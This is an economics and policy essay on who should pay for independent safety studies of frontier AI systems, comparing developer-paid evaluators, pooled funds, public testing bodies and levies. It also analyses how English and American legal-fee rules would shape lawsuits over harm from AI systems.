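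Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

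The point about access is the strongest of these. Brundage and colleagues describe the same pressure on evaluators in general, who may hold back findings that would upset a developer if they need its cooperation to see its next model. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure. A developer that expelled a well-known evaluator would attract suspicion, but it might be able to offer less access next time without anyone noticing.

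Donations raise other suspicions. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about AI catastrophes. So an evaluator may seem too friendly to developers to some people and too hostile to others. Publishing its methods and detailed results would answer both complaints better than changing its donors.

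### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company with capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion would then contribute about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large US companies pay for financial audits.

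An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set standards for assessors, rotate them after a set period with one developer, and give them a protected way to report interference. The proposal includes central payment and outside selection, as in Gujarat. It also calls for more than one person to check the work, but it has no equivalent of Gujarat's unannounced repeat measurements.

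The suggested contributions would probably be too small for thorough studies of every major release. If five developers paid an average of $30 million a year, the fund would have $150 million a year. If each developer released two systems a year, the ten studies would cost $200 million with verifiers who could work as cheaply as the developer, or $600 million with verifiers who had to learn each system from scratch, as the regulator does in the running example. To cover this, the contribution would need to rise to between about 0.07% and 0.2% of capital spending, which is still a small share. Giving verifiers good access would save more money than any cut in their fees.

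A more serious weakness of a voluntary fund is that the companies most in need of scrutiny have the most reason to stay out, because they save their contribution and can still choose their own verifier. Members could also threaten to leave. If one of five equal contributors left over a strict report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income, which puts less pressure on the verifier than the risk of losing all of its own. But the fund could still become lenient if all its members disliked strict reports. Compulsory contributions would solve much of this, provided developers had no control over appointments to the fund's board.

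Brundage and colleagues also list insurers and business customers as possible payers. They find insurers promising because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer cares only about the harm it has agreed to cover. Suppose it covers up to $500 million of the $10 billion harm in the running example. With a 10% chance of that harm, its expected loss is $50 million, so it might pay for a $20 million study but not a $60 million one. At either price, the study would be worth $800 million to society before subtracting its cost.

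Brundage and colleagues recommend none of these payers in *Frontier AI Auditing* because they think there is too little evidence to choose one, and they call for urgent research. Meanwhile, they propose other ways to limit conflicts of interest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees company accountants, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

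These safeguards would make dishonesty riskier, but developers could still reward lenient auditors with repeat business. Some evaluators have started setting rules for themselves. METR, Transluce and others founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) records that evaluators have since proposed minimum conditions governing access, payments that depend on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. But voluntary rules do little if developers can hire evaluators who haven't adopted them.

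### The case for direct payment

Developers have good practical reasons for wanting to hire verifiers themselves. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) argues that developers' own teams know their systems best, and that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure work. A developer can bring in the right specialist when the results will be most useful. For instance, reviewing a test's design helps most while there is still time to change it. The developer also needs confidence that assessors will protect its secrets, especially if they handle versions of a model with fewer safeguards.

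Delay can cost far more than the study. If the system in the running example earns its $2 billion profit evenly over two years, before a newer one replaces it, a three-month wait for a verifier would cost the developer $250 million. A fund that looked for an assessor only once a model was finished would be very unpopular. It could avoid the delay by assigning assessors in advance, as the Gujarat researchers did at the start of each year.

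Finding verifiers with the right expertise is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluation groups probably employ only a few hundred people to work on the most advanced AI. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks, so it would make no sense to choose between them by lot for a biological study. The fund would have to draw from the few groups qualified for each subject. If there were only two, a developer could guess which would be chosen and try to stay on good terms with both. More verifiers would make random assignment more useful, but training them takes money and time.

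Direct payment may be the quickest way to provide that money. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution Koivula and Tlaie suggest.

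The size of the deal also creates a conflict. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also wrote in October that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is large and has many other clients, so it may not need Anthropic's money to survive. But it also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, and a close relationship with a leading developer could be valuable for that work. Enron's auditor had a similar mix of roles.

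The need for access is the weakest argument for having developers pay verifiers directly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues surveyed existing arrangements, many of which developers had negotiated themselves. Evaluators usually had a few weeks at most, sometimes only days, and rarely if ever saw a model's training data or inner workings. METR has since obtained much deeper access at Anthropic without taking a fee. Access depends on the developer's permission or a legal duty, and a developer can give an assigned verifier the same building pass and computer accounts as one it hired.

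Who should choose the verifier depends mostly on what the work is for. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between outsiders who add to a developer's own testing and those who check its claims. A developer that wants help finding faults before release should be free to hire whomever it likes, since a lenient tester would mislead only the developer. When the report is meant to persuade a regulator or the public, somebody else should choose. A fund could keep a list of qualified specialists and assign one several months before each release. The developer could object to a choice on stated grounds, such as poor security, but the fund would pick the replacement.

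## Paying the regulator by tax or by fee, and who bears the cost in the end

A government that chooses the verifier, or does the study itself, can pay with general taxes or charge the developers. So far, governments have paid for public testing of advanced AI mostly with taxes.

### Public testing paid from taxes

A tax-funded tester doesn't lose income when it reports that a system is dangerous. It can also use information that most private verifiers aren't allowed to see. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, testers need to know which steps real attackers find hard, and governments keep much of that secret. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

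Taxpayers who pay for a study also have a good claim to see its results. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) announced the institute's first public account of how AI capabilities are changing. But a test that relies on secret knowledge is hard to publish in full, so the public may have to choose between the best test and the most open one.

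Tax funding protects a tester from developers but not from politicians. The US government's AI testing agency, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and has started reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could tone down the agency's findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration plans to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House.

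Public money doesn't guarantee access to models either. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. It took 17 days to restore access.

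The three main public bodies differ in both money and power:

| Body | Money | Staff | Can it demand access to a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year (about $89 million) | More than 100 technical staff | No |
| US CAISSI | About $10 million a year | Small teams | No, it relies on voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit | Yes, since August 2026 |

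The EU figures come from a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Many of those people do work other than enforcement, such as promoting AI. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that 71 people work in the two units that enforce the rules, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

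Budgets are rising elsewhere too. The UK's science and technology department, DSIT, has set aside £240 million for the institute over four years, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £120 million but gives no period. If both sums cover the same four years, the institute will have £90 million a year, or about $120 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out a request to Congress to raise the US center's budget from $11 million to $28 million.

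These sums are small compared with what developers spend. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, more than 50 times the UK institute's annual budget and about 500 times the US center's. Anthropic's planned $200 million a year for evaluation capacity is more than twice the UK institute's budget. If a regulator's study costs $60 million, as in the running example, the US center could pay for a sixth of one study a year.

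### Why charge developers

The usual argument for charging developers is that those who create a risk should pay to have it checked. Charging them also affects which systems they submit. Suppose a developer expects a $30 million profit from a system that would cost the regulator $60 million to study. The developer would apply if taxpayers covered the study, but would drop the system if it had to pay. Dropping it is the better result unless customers would gain at least $30 million more than they would pay for the system.

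Raising taxes also has a cost, because it discourages some work and investment. For many years the US budget office told federal agencies to count an extra 25 cents of cost for every tax dollar they spent, which would bring the cost of the $60 million study to $75 million.

A regulator's budget can grow with the industry if it charges companies a percentage of their revenue. A levy of 0.1% on the $16.3 billion of revenue in Anthropic's prospectus would raise $16.3 million, more than the US center's budget. A tax-funded agency has to persuade politicians to give it more money as its work grows.

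Some developers voluntarily give money or computing to public bodies. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to a research programme run by the UK institute, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide up to £200 million in model credits to a separate British biosecurity laboratory. Neither gift pays for a review of the donor's own models, but a government that relies on such gifts may hesitate to upset the donors. A compulsory charge avoids this problem because the developer can't choose to stop paying.

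### Three decades of drug fees

The United States has charged companies for drug reviews since 1992. Companies had complained about long waits, and they accepted the fees on the understanding that the FDA would hire more reviewers and aim to meet deadlines. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs.

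GAO found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. For safety reasons, companies later withdrew 3.10% of the drugs approved in 1985–92 and 3.47% of those approved in 1993–2000. With roughly 260 approvals in the later period, that difference amounts to about one drug, so it is weak evidence of whether the fees made reviewers careless.

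The deadlines are more worrying. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that these drugs later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings. FDA staff had disputed the data behind an earlier version of this finding. Drugs approved at the last minute may also have been harder cases to begin with, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result.

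Faster approval also has benefits. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew took away at most 56,000. The balance might be much less favorable for faster AI approval, because an unsafe AI system could harm people who never chose to use it.

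A regulator could operate with or without review deadlines whether it is funded by taxes or fees, but in practice companies that pay for a review expect a prompt answer. An AI developer that loses $250 million from a three-month delay would gladly pay several million dollars for a deadline. If a regulator agrees to one, it should be able to pause the review period when a test turns up something its staff don't understand.

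### Nuclear plants and online platforms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It bills them a little over $300 an hour for reviewing applications and inspecting plants, and collects the rest through annual fees. The annual fee for each operating power reactor is around $5 million.

Hourly billing charges each company for the work it causes, but the applicant can't be sure of the total in advance, and the agency has little financial reason to work quickly. It is also poorly suited to new technology, because the agency has to write the rules for a new kind of reactor before there is an applicant to bill. Congress has therefore let the commission pay for that preparation from taxes, and has cut the hourly rate for developers of advanced reactors by more than half. AI regulators have the same difficulty paying for test methods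 for systems that don't exist yet.

The European Union charges very large online platforms and search engines a levy to fund their supervision under the Digital Services Act. The European Commission estimates the cost and divides it according to how many people in the EU use each service. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual profit.

Meta and TikTok challenged the first of these fees, and the EU's General Court ruled in their favor on procedural grounds in September 2025. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in decisions addressed to individual companies. It should have used a delegated act, a more formal rule that the European Parliament and member states can block. The court left the fees in place for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected this. An AI levy could avoid the problem if lawmakers wrote its formula into the law itself.

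The profit-based cap on fees would suit AI badly, because loss-making platforms pay nothing under it and the others make up the difference. Anthropic reported a loss in its prospectus, so it would owe nothing for the period that loss covers. Revenue would be a better basis, as would spending on AI, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest for their fund.

### Which charges make an agency eager to please

An agency funded by application fees has a reason to keep applicants happy. Suppose it has annual fixed costs of $400 million and spends another $20 million on each review. With ten applications a year, it needs to charge $60 million for each. If strict reviews lead two applicants to launch in another country instead, its income falls by $120 million but its costs fall by only $40 million, so it has to cut $80 million in staff costs. If it had collected the same $600 million through a general levy,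 losing two applicants would leave it with a $40 million surplus.

A regulator funded by fees is under the most pressure to approve systems when developers can choose between regulators, and the least when developers need its permission to sell anywhere. Charging developers only after approval would increase the pressure, because the agency would lose the fee each time it refused.

The FDA's fees are closer to a general levy than they look. The law sets a total for the year, and about 80% comes from annual fees on products already on the market, so losing one application makes little difference to the agency's revenue. Renewal of the fee law puts more pressure on the agency. The law expires every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. If Congress failed to renew the law, the agency would lose much of its staff.

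A general levy, however, removes the deterrent to bluffing in Tetenov's model, because a developer that owes the same amount whether or not it applies pays nothing extra for another application. The government can keep the deterrent and still fund the agency through the levy by charging for each application and sending that money to the treasury. Any refund after a pass should also come from the treasury, because otherwise the agency would save money by failing applicants.

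Reviews should probably be funded by a levy, and secret work and research into test methods that everyone can use by taxes. Lawmakers should set the levy for several years at a time so that an angry developer or minister cannot quickly cut the agency's income.

### Who ends up paying

The company that receives the bill may not bear the cost. Suppose a developer sells a monthly subscription that costs it $20 per customer to run. At a price of P dollars it attracts (100 − P) million subscribers, so its monthly profit in millions of dollars is

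(P − 20) × (100 − P).

The most profitable price is $60, which brings in 40 million subscribers and a profit of $1.6 billion a month. Suppose the developer must pay for a one-off $20 million study. Its profit is $20 million lower at every price, so $60 is still the most profitable price and investors bear the whole cost of the study.

Unlike a fixed charge, a levy of $2 per subscription raises the cost of serving each customer, in this case to $22. The developer's most profitable price rises by $1 to $61, so customers bear half of the levy. With 39 million subscribers remaining, the levy raises $78 million a month. But the developer's profit falls by $79 million, and customers lose about another $39.5 million through higher prices and cancelled subscriptions. The fixed charge is therefore a much less wasteful way to raise money, unless each extra subscriber adds to the danger.

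With many competing sellers, customers bear a share of such a levy equal to

supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity).

An elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity supplied or demanded changes when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% change in price changes supply by 3% and demand by 1%, customers bear three-quarters of the levy. They bear less if they can easily switch to an alternative without a levy, such as a free model they run themselves.

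Customers can end up paying for even a fixed charge in the long run. If it keeps new companies out of the market, those that remain face less competition and can raise their prices. Suppliers may bear part of the cost too. When chips are scarce and their maker earns a large profit on each one, the price may fall if the charge leaves developers with less to spend on them. Taxpayers also contribute if a developer can deduct the cost of a safety study from its taxable profit. At the US corporate tax rate of 21%, a profitable developer saves $4.2 million in tax on a $20 million study, while one making a loss saves nothing right away.

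### Why a fixed cost weighs more on small developers

A thorough safety study costs about the same whether a system has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose two developers each need a $20 million study, and each normally makes a profit of 10% of revenue:

| | Smaller developer | Larger developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Study as a share of revenue | 20% | 0.2% |
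| Profit before the study | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Profit after paying for its own study | Loss of $10 million | $980 million |
| Payment if both share $40 million by revenue | About $0.4 million | About $39.6 million |

To recover the cost in a year, the smaller developer would have to raise its prices by 20% without losing any customers. It can't do that if it competes with the larger one, which needs a rise of only 0.2%. Large developers may therefore support an expensive testing rule partly because it keeps out rivals.

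Sharing the bill by revenue removes most of this disadvantage for smaller developers, but it makes the larger developer help pay for its competitor's study. It also gives developers less reason to drop a system that isn't worth the cost of checking. The FDA takes a narrower approach. It can waive the fee on a small company's first application, but the company must still pay for its own trials. Size thresholds in AI bills go further by exempting some developers altogether.

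Revenue can be a misleading measure of what a developer can afford. Safe Superintelligence, an AI company founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year or so without selling a product. Anyone training a system to compete with the most advanced models must spend heavily on computing, so a $20 million study may add little to the total. The cost is harder to bear for companies that adapt other developers' models, but they can often share one study of the underlying model.

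A small developer's system may be as dangerous as a large one's. Lawmakers can reduce what the developer pays without making the checks on its system less careful.

### When a developer can't pay for the harm

Instead of charging small developers in advance, a government could let them release their systems and make them pay for any harm afterward. But a company may lack the assets to pay what a court orders, in which case economists call it judgment-proof. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains that such a company takes too little care because it can lose no more than everything it owns, however much its victims lose.

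In the running example, a study stops an unsafe system from going on sale, which saves the developer from having to compensate victims but loses it the $2 billion profit. This happens one time in ten. The developer gains from paying $20 million for the study only if

10% × (the most it could pay victims − $2 billion) > $20 million,

so it must be able to pay more than $2.2 billion. If it still has the whole $2 billion profit when the victims sue, it needs only a little over $200 million in other assets. But if it has already spent the profit or paid it to shareholders, it needs $2.2 billion from elsewhere. A developer with $500 million left would release the system untested, because it would expect to pay only $50 million for a risk that costs society $1 billion.

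Large developers can be judgment-proof too. Much of an AI company's value lies in its models and expected future sales, and that value could collapse after a catastrophe, just when victims needed compensation. A company can also put a risky product in a subsidiary that owns very little. Even in a good year, few developers could pay for $100 billion in harm.

Compulsory insurance can help pay for harm caused by AI systems. US nuclear operators must carry about $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after a serious accident they would all contribute to a shared pool, bringing the total to around $16 billion. But insurers may refuse to cover AI risks they can't estimate, and victims still bear the cost of any harm beyond the limit.

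Paying before release avoids much of the problem, because the developer needs only $20 million for the study, not $10 billion for the harm. Liability is still useful for dangers that nobody thought to test for, especially when the developer has enough money to take the threat of a lawsuit seriously.

The companies least able to afford a $20 million study are often also the least able to compensate victims, which is a reason not to simply exempt them. A government could lend a small developer the cost of the study and collect repayment from its sales if the system passes. If the system fails, the public loses $20 million but avoids the $10 billion of harm. To discourage developers from seeking loans for systems they expect to fail, the government could require a deposit that the developer loses if the system fails.

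## English and American fee rules: who pays when safety is disputed in court

The threat of liability makes a developer more careful only if somebody is willing to sue, which depends partly on who pays for the lawyers and expert witnesses. In the United States each side usually pays its own legal costs, whoever wins (the American rule). In most other Western countries the loser pays some or all of the winner's costs (the English rule). Some US laws, such as those on civil rights and antitrust, use one-way fee shifting, in which a losing defendant pays the claimant's costs but a losing claimant doesn't pay the defendant's.

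One argument for the American rule, which the US Supreme Court noted in 1967, is that poor people might be afraid to go to court if losing meant paying the other side's lawyers (Braeutigam, Owen and Panzar, *An Economic Analysis of Alternative Fee Shifting Systems*, 1984). Supporters of the English rule reply that people who turn out to be right shouldn't have to pay for proving it. Which rule helps a challenger more depends mostly on the challenger's chance of winning.

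### What a lawsuit is worth to a challenger

Suppose a group of businesses claims that an unsafe AI system caused them heavy losses, and considers suing the developer. Let p be their chance of winning, D the damages they would receive, c their own legal costs and d the developer's, with expert evidence included in both. Shavell (1981), in *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial*, assumes that people sue if they expect to gain money on average. The average gain is:

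- **American rule:** pD − c
- **English rule:** pD − (1 − p)(c + d)
- **One-way fee shifting:** pD − (1 − p)c

Under the American rule, the businesses pay their own legal costs whether they win or lose. Under the English rule, they pay nothing if they win and both sides' costs if they lose. Under one-way fee shifting, they pay nothing if they win and only their own costs if they lose.

Suppose the case would cost the businesses $40 million and the developer $60 million. The businesses would spend less than the $120 million that a challenger's full safety study costs in the running example, because they need evidence about only one failure that has already happened. The table compares a large claim that will probably fail with a smaller one that will probably succeed:

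| Claim | American rule | English rule | One-way fee shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million, 30% chance of winning | $5 million | −$25 million | $17 million |
| $45 million, 80% chance of winning | −$4 million | $16 million | $28 million |

The businesses would bring only the large, doubtful claim under the American rule and only the smaller, stronger claim under the English rule. Both claims would be worth bringing under one-way fee shifting.

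The English rule replaces a certain bill of $40 million with a chance of a $100 million one. It helps the businesses if (1 − p)(c + d) is less than c, which means that

p > d ÷ (c + d).

Here the switching point is 60 ÷ 100, or 60%. The size of the claim makes no difference to it.

Shavell expects the English rule to reduce lawsuits over car accidents, where victims often struggle to prove that the other driver was at fault. For very dangerous activities, courts often apply strict liability, so victims usually have a good chance of winning, and the English rule should encourage them to sue. The rule could therefore discourage lawsuits against AI developers in a country that requires proof of carelessness, and encourage them in one that doesn't.

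The burden of persuasion matters in the same way. Suppose the businesses would win 30% of such cases, the developer would win 30%, and the evidence is too balanced to decide the other 40%. If the businesses have the burden, they win 30% of the time, and the English rule makes their $150 million claim worth $30 million less than the American rule does. If the developer has the burden, the businesses win 70% of the time, and the English rule makes the claim worth $10 million more. Lawmakers therefore can't sensibly choose a fee rule until they decide who has the burden.

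### When the developer spends more

A developer can raise the switching point by spending more on its defence. If it spends $160 million instead of $60 million, the switching point rises from 60% to 80%. The strong $45 million claim is then worth −$4 million under both rules. If the developer spends $360 million, the businesses need a 90% chance of winning before the English rule helps them. Under the American rule, extra spending by the developer hurts the businesses only if it makes them less likely to win.

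The English rule also makes this spending cheaper for a developer that expects to win. If the businesses have a 30% chance of winning, each extra dollar of spending costs the developer 30 cents on average and the businesses 70 cents. Katz (1998) concludes in *Indemnity of Legal Fees* that fee shifting reinforces the advantage of the side already more likely to win.

Courts limit this by making losers pay only reasonable costs. Winners of UK patent cases usually recover half to two-thirds of what they spent, according to *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation* (Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues, 2021). If winners recovered 60%, the doubtful $150 million claim would be worth −$13 million and the strong $45 million claim $8 million. Katz also mentions American proposals to cap what a loser pays the winner at the amount the loser spent on its own case. In this example, the cap would lower the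 switching point from 60% to 50%, and the developer couldn't raise it again by hiring more lawyers. But each extra dollar the businesses spent on their own case would increase what they might have to pay the developer.

Developers may be able to change the rule by contract. Katz notes that some American leases make tenants pay the landlord's legal fees after a dispute over rent but don't make landlords pay the tenant's. An AI developer could try to include a similar term in its conditions of use. The term probably wouldn't bind someone who never agreed to it, such as a patient in a hospital that a criminal attacked using the developer's system.

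### The risk of a ruinous bill

A challenger may refuse to sue even when it would gain on average, because it can't afford to lose. Shavell describes a person with $5,000 who could spend $1,000 suing for $10,000. Someone who cared only about the average result would sue if the chance of winning were above 10%, but a cautious person would need a chance of about 13.5%, under one common way of modelling caution.

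The English rule widens the gap between winning and losing. On the $150 million claim, the businesses gain $110 million or lose $40 million under the American rule, but gain $150 million or lose $100 million under the English rule. With one-way fee shifting, they gain $150 million or lose $40 million. Even the strong $45 million claim, worth $16 million on average under the English rule, has a one-in-five chance of losing them $100 million. A group with $60 million in assets would risk bankruptcy to win $45 million, while a developer with billions of dollars could treat either result as an ordinary business expense.

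The English rule would probably frighten challengers with some money more than those with almost none, who couldn't pay the developer's costs anyway (the judgment-proof problem again, on the challenger's side). Yet the challengers with some money can better afford to gather good evidence.

A court could avoid punishing reasonable challengers by making the loser pay the winner's legal costs only when the winner wins easily. Katz reports that, in a model by Lucian Bebchuk and Howard Chang, a well-designed rule of this kind encourages strong claims and discourages frivolous ones better than either the American or the English rule. Such a rule would suit AI cases where honest experts disagree, since a challenger that loses narrowly has probably raised a reasonable doubt. But the two sides might spend more arguing about whether the win was narrow.

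### Why the parties might not settle

Most civil cases end in a settlement. Both sides save trial costs by settling, so in Shavell's model they go to trial only if the challenger is much more optimistic about its case than the developer is. Suppose that they agree on the damages but disagree on the chance that the challenger will win. Under the American rule, they go to trial if

(challenger's estimate − developer's estimate) × D > c + d.

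Under the English rule, they go to trial if

(challenger's estimate − developer's estimate) × (D + c + d) > c + d.

With the $150 million claim, the case goes to trial only if the two sides' estimates differ by at least 67 percentage points under the American rule, but only 40 points under the English rule.

Suppose the businesses think they have an 80% chance of winning and the developer thinks they have 30%. Under the American rule, the businesses would accept anything above $80 million and the developer would pay up to $105 million, so they can settle. Under the English rule, the businesses want at least $100 million and the developer will pay no more than $75 million, so they cannot settle. Each side expects the other to pay the legal bills, so neither sees much to save by settling. Disagreements like this could be common in AI cases, because the science is immature enough for each side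 to find experts who believe in its case.

Other effects encourage settlement. The English rule makes a trial riskier, which cautious people want to avoid, and more expensive, so both sides save more by settling. If the two sides agree on the chance of winning and disagree only about the damages, the fee rule makes no difference in Shavell's model. Katz therefore concludes that theory can't determine whether the English rule leads to more settlements or fewer.

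It's also unclear whether more settlements in AI cases would be good for the public. A trial usually puts some of the evidence on the public record, while a private settlement may keep it secret. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, points out that defendants settle because it reduces what they expect a lawsuit to cost them, which weakens the threat of being sued. But settlement can also strengthen that threat, since more victims may sue if they can avoid the cost of a trial.

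### Why each case costs more

The English rule gives both sides a reason to spend more on each case. Suppose the businesses with the $150 million claim could raise their chance of winning by half a percentage point by hiring another expert for $1 million. Under the American rule, the expert adds only $750,000 to the damages they can expect, so they don't hire one. Under the English rule, winning also saves them from a $100 million bill, so half a point is worth $1.25 million. They pay the expert only if they lose, which happens about 70% of the time, so the expert costs them about $700,000 on average and they hire one. The developer has similar reasons to hire its own.

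Braeutigam and colleagues prove, under fairly general assumptions, that the two sides together spend more on a case that goes to trial under the English rule than under the American one. One-way fee shifting also increases their total spending, whichever side it favours. One side might still spend less, for example if it thinks its opponent's spending has made its own efforts pointless. The paper also finds that, without stronger assumptions, it is impossible to tell whether the English rule discourages weak cases.

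In 1987 Katz used a simple model and data on American civil cases to estimate that moving to the English rule would raise spending per case by about 125%. If both sides' costs rose by that much and their efforts cancelled out, total costs in the example would rise from $100 million to $225 million. The strong $45 million claim would then be worth −$9 million under the English rule instead of $16 million. It is worth −$4 million under the American rule, so higher spending could wipe out the English rule's benefit to small, well-founded claims. In a survey, Katz accepts that nobody knows whether fee shifting helps people with such claims.

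The increase in spending depends on how much the parties can affect the result. Katz describes a model by the economist Charles Plott in which the English rule adds nothing to spending if the result is beyond the parties' control, but makes spending grow without limit if the result depends only on their efforts. An AI case with thin evidence and no settled test methods could be close to the second extreme. Some of the extra money might pay for new tests that benefit the public, but some would go to lawyers and opposing experts.

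### Florida's five years of loser pays

The best-known evidence on the English rule comes from Florida, which applied it to medical malpractice cases from 1980 to 1985. The state medical association had supported the rule, but by 1985 Florida's doctors wanted to abolish it. Several plaintiffs had won large verdicts, and one doctor had received a multi-million-dollar bill for the other side's lawyers.

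Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, and in an earlier paper, used insurers' records to compare malpractice claims under the two rules. Helland and Yoon (2014), in *Estimating Effects of English Rule on Litigation Outcomes*, later repeated the comparison with more data, counting only claims that patients had filed in court. Their results disagree on two of the three main outcomes:

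| Outcome | Hughes and Snyder: American rule | Hughes and Snyder: English rule | Helland and Yoon: American rule | Helland and Yoon: English rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient dropped the claim | 44% | 54% | 36% | 33% |
| Remaining claims that settled | 81% | 88% | 79% | 74% |
| Trials that the patient won | 11% | 22% | 17% | 25% |

Hughes and Snyder found that patients dropped more claims under the English rule, and that more of the remaining claims settled. But after adjusting for differences between the cases, they found that the rule made trials more likely among the claims patients pursued. They concluded that it still reduced the total number of trials, because patients dropped many of the claims that would otherwise have gone to court. Helland and Yoon found slightly fewer dropped claims and more trials under the English rule. They also found fewer dropped claims in a sample more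 like Hughes and Snyder's.

Both pairs of researchers found that patients won more often at trial under the English rule. Hughes and Snyder also found that the average award after a win rose from about $216,000 to $321,000 in 1980 dollars. The awards are hard to compare because the English rule may have changed which cases went to trial. Helland and Yoon estimated that about a fifth of the trials under the English rule would have settled under the American rule. They didn't know which ones, so they calculated the results twice, assuming first that these trials had produced the largest awards and then the smallest. Either way, the median award was higher under the English rule, at $335,000 or more in 2011 dollars compared with $225,000, but the average could have been higher or lower.

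Helland and Yoon found that average settlements also rose, from at most $268,000 to $321,000. The evidence that spending rose is weaker. Hughes and Snyder found that defendants' costs rose by about $13,000 per trial and $7,600 per settled case in 1980 dollars, which Katz considers consistent with the 125% estimate. Helland and Yoon couldn't confirm an increase in average or median costs.

The larger awards may mean that patients with weak claims stayed away. Hughes and Snyder acknowledge that higher legal costs may instead have driven away people with small claims, valid or not. In AI cases, the same effect would deter customers who each suffered modest but genuine harm. Florida also excused insolvent losers from paying the winner's costs, so its experience is weak evidence of how a poor challenger would react without that exception.

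### England's cap on costs

Further evidence comes from England, where in October 2010 a specialist intellectual property court capped how much of the winner's costs the loser had to pay. The cap was £50,000 for the main trial and up to £25,000 more for later hearings on damages. The High Court, which also hears intellectual property cases, did not introduce a cap. Helmers and colleagues examined the paper files of more than 2,000 cases from both courts between 2007 and 2013.

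The number of patent cases in the specialist court rose from eight in 2010 to 25 in 2011. Patent cases in the High Court also nearly doubled that year, so the cap can't explain the whole increase. Using data from the full period and adjusting for the High Court's trend, Helmers and colleagues estimate that patent filings in the specialist court rose by about 65%. They found no clear overall increase in other intellectual property cases, which usually cost less and so were less likely to reach the cap.

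Smaller claimants won less often after the change and settled more often, while larger claimants spent less. This fits Helmers and colleagues' model, which predicts more settlements, fewer claimant wins and lower claimant spending when a cap increases the number of cases. But these results come from only 15 patent cases in the specialist court before the cap and 52 after it. The court also introduced a £500,000 limit on damages in 2011, though this probably had little effect because the average patent claim was worth less than half that.

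A cap also protects challengers from an opponent's unlimited spending. Suppose both sides' costs exceed a cap of K, so that the loser always pays the winner K. A suit is then worth

pD − c + (2p − 1)K.

The switching point is 50%, however much the developer spends. With a $10 million cap, the doubtful $150 million claim is worth $1 million and the strong $45 million claim $2 million, so the businesses could bring either. Neither the American rule nor the full English rule made both claims worthwhile. The cap also discourages wasteful spending, because each side pays for all of its own spending beyond $10 million.

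England moved in the opposite direction by making losing defendants pay more of the winner's costs. Claimants' lawyers who worked on a "no win, no fee" basis could already charge an extra success fee if they won, which clients paid out of their damages. For accidents from 1 April 2000 onwards, the government made the losing defendant pay that fee instead. Fenn, Grembi and Rickman, in *'No Win, No Fee', Cost-Shifting and the Costs of Civil Litigation*, used a large insurer's records to compare workplace injury claims for accidents just before and just after that date. Costs rose by about 25%. Workers hurt a few days apart should otherwise have had similar claims, so this is stronger evidence than Florida's that people spend more when somebody else may have to pay.

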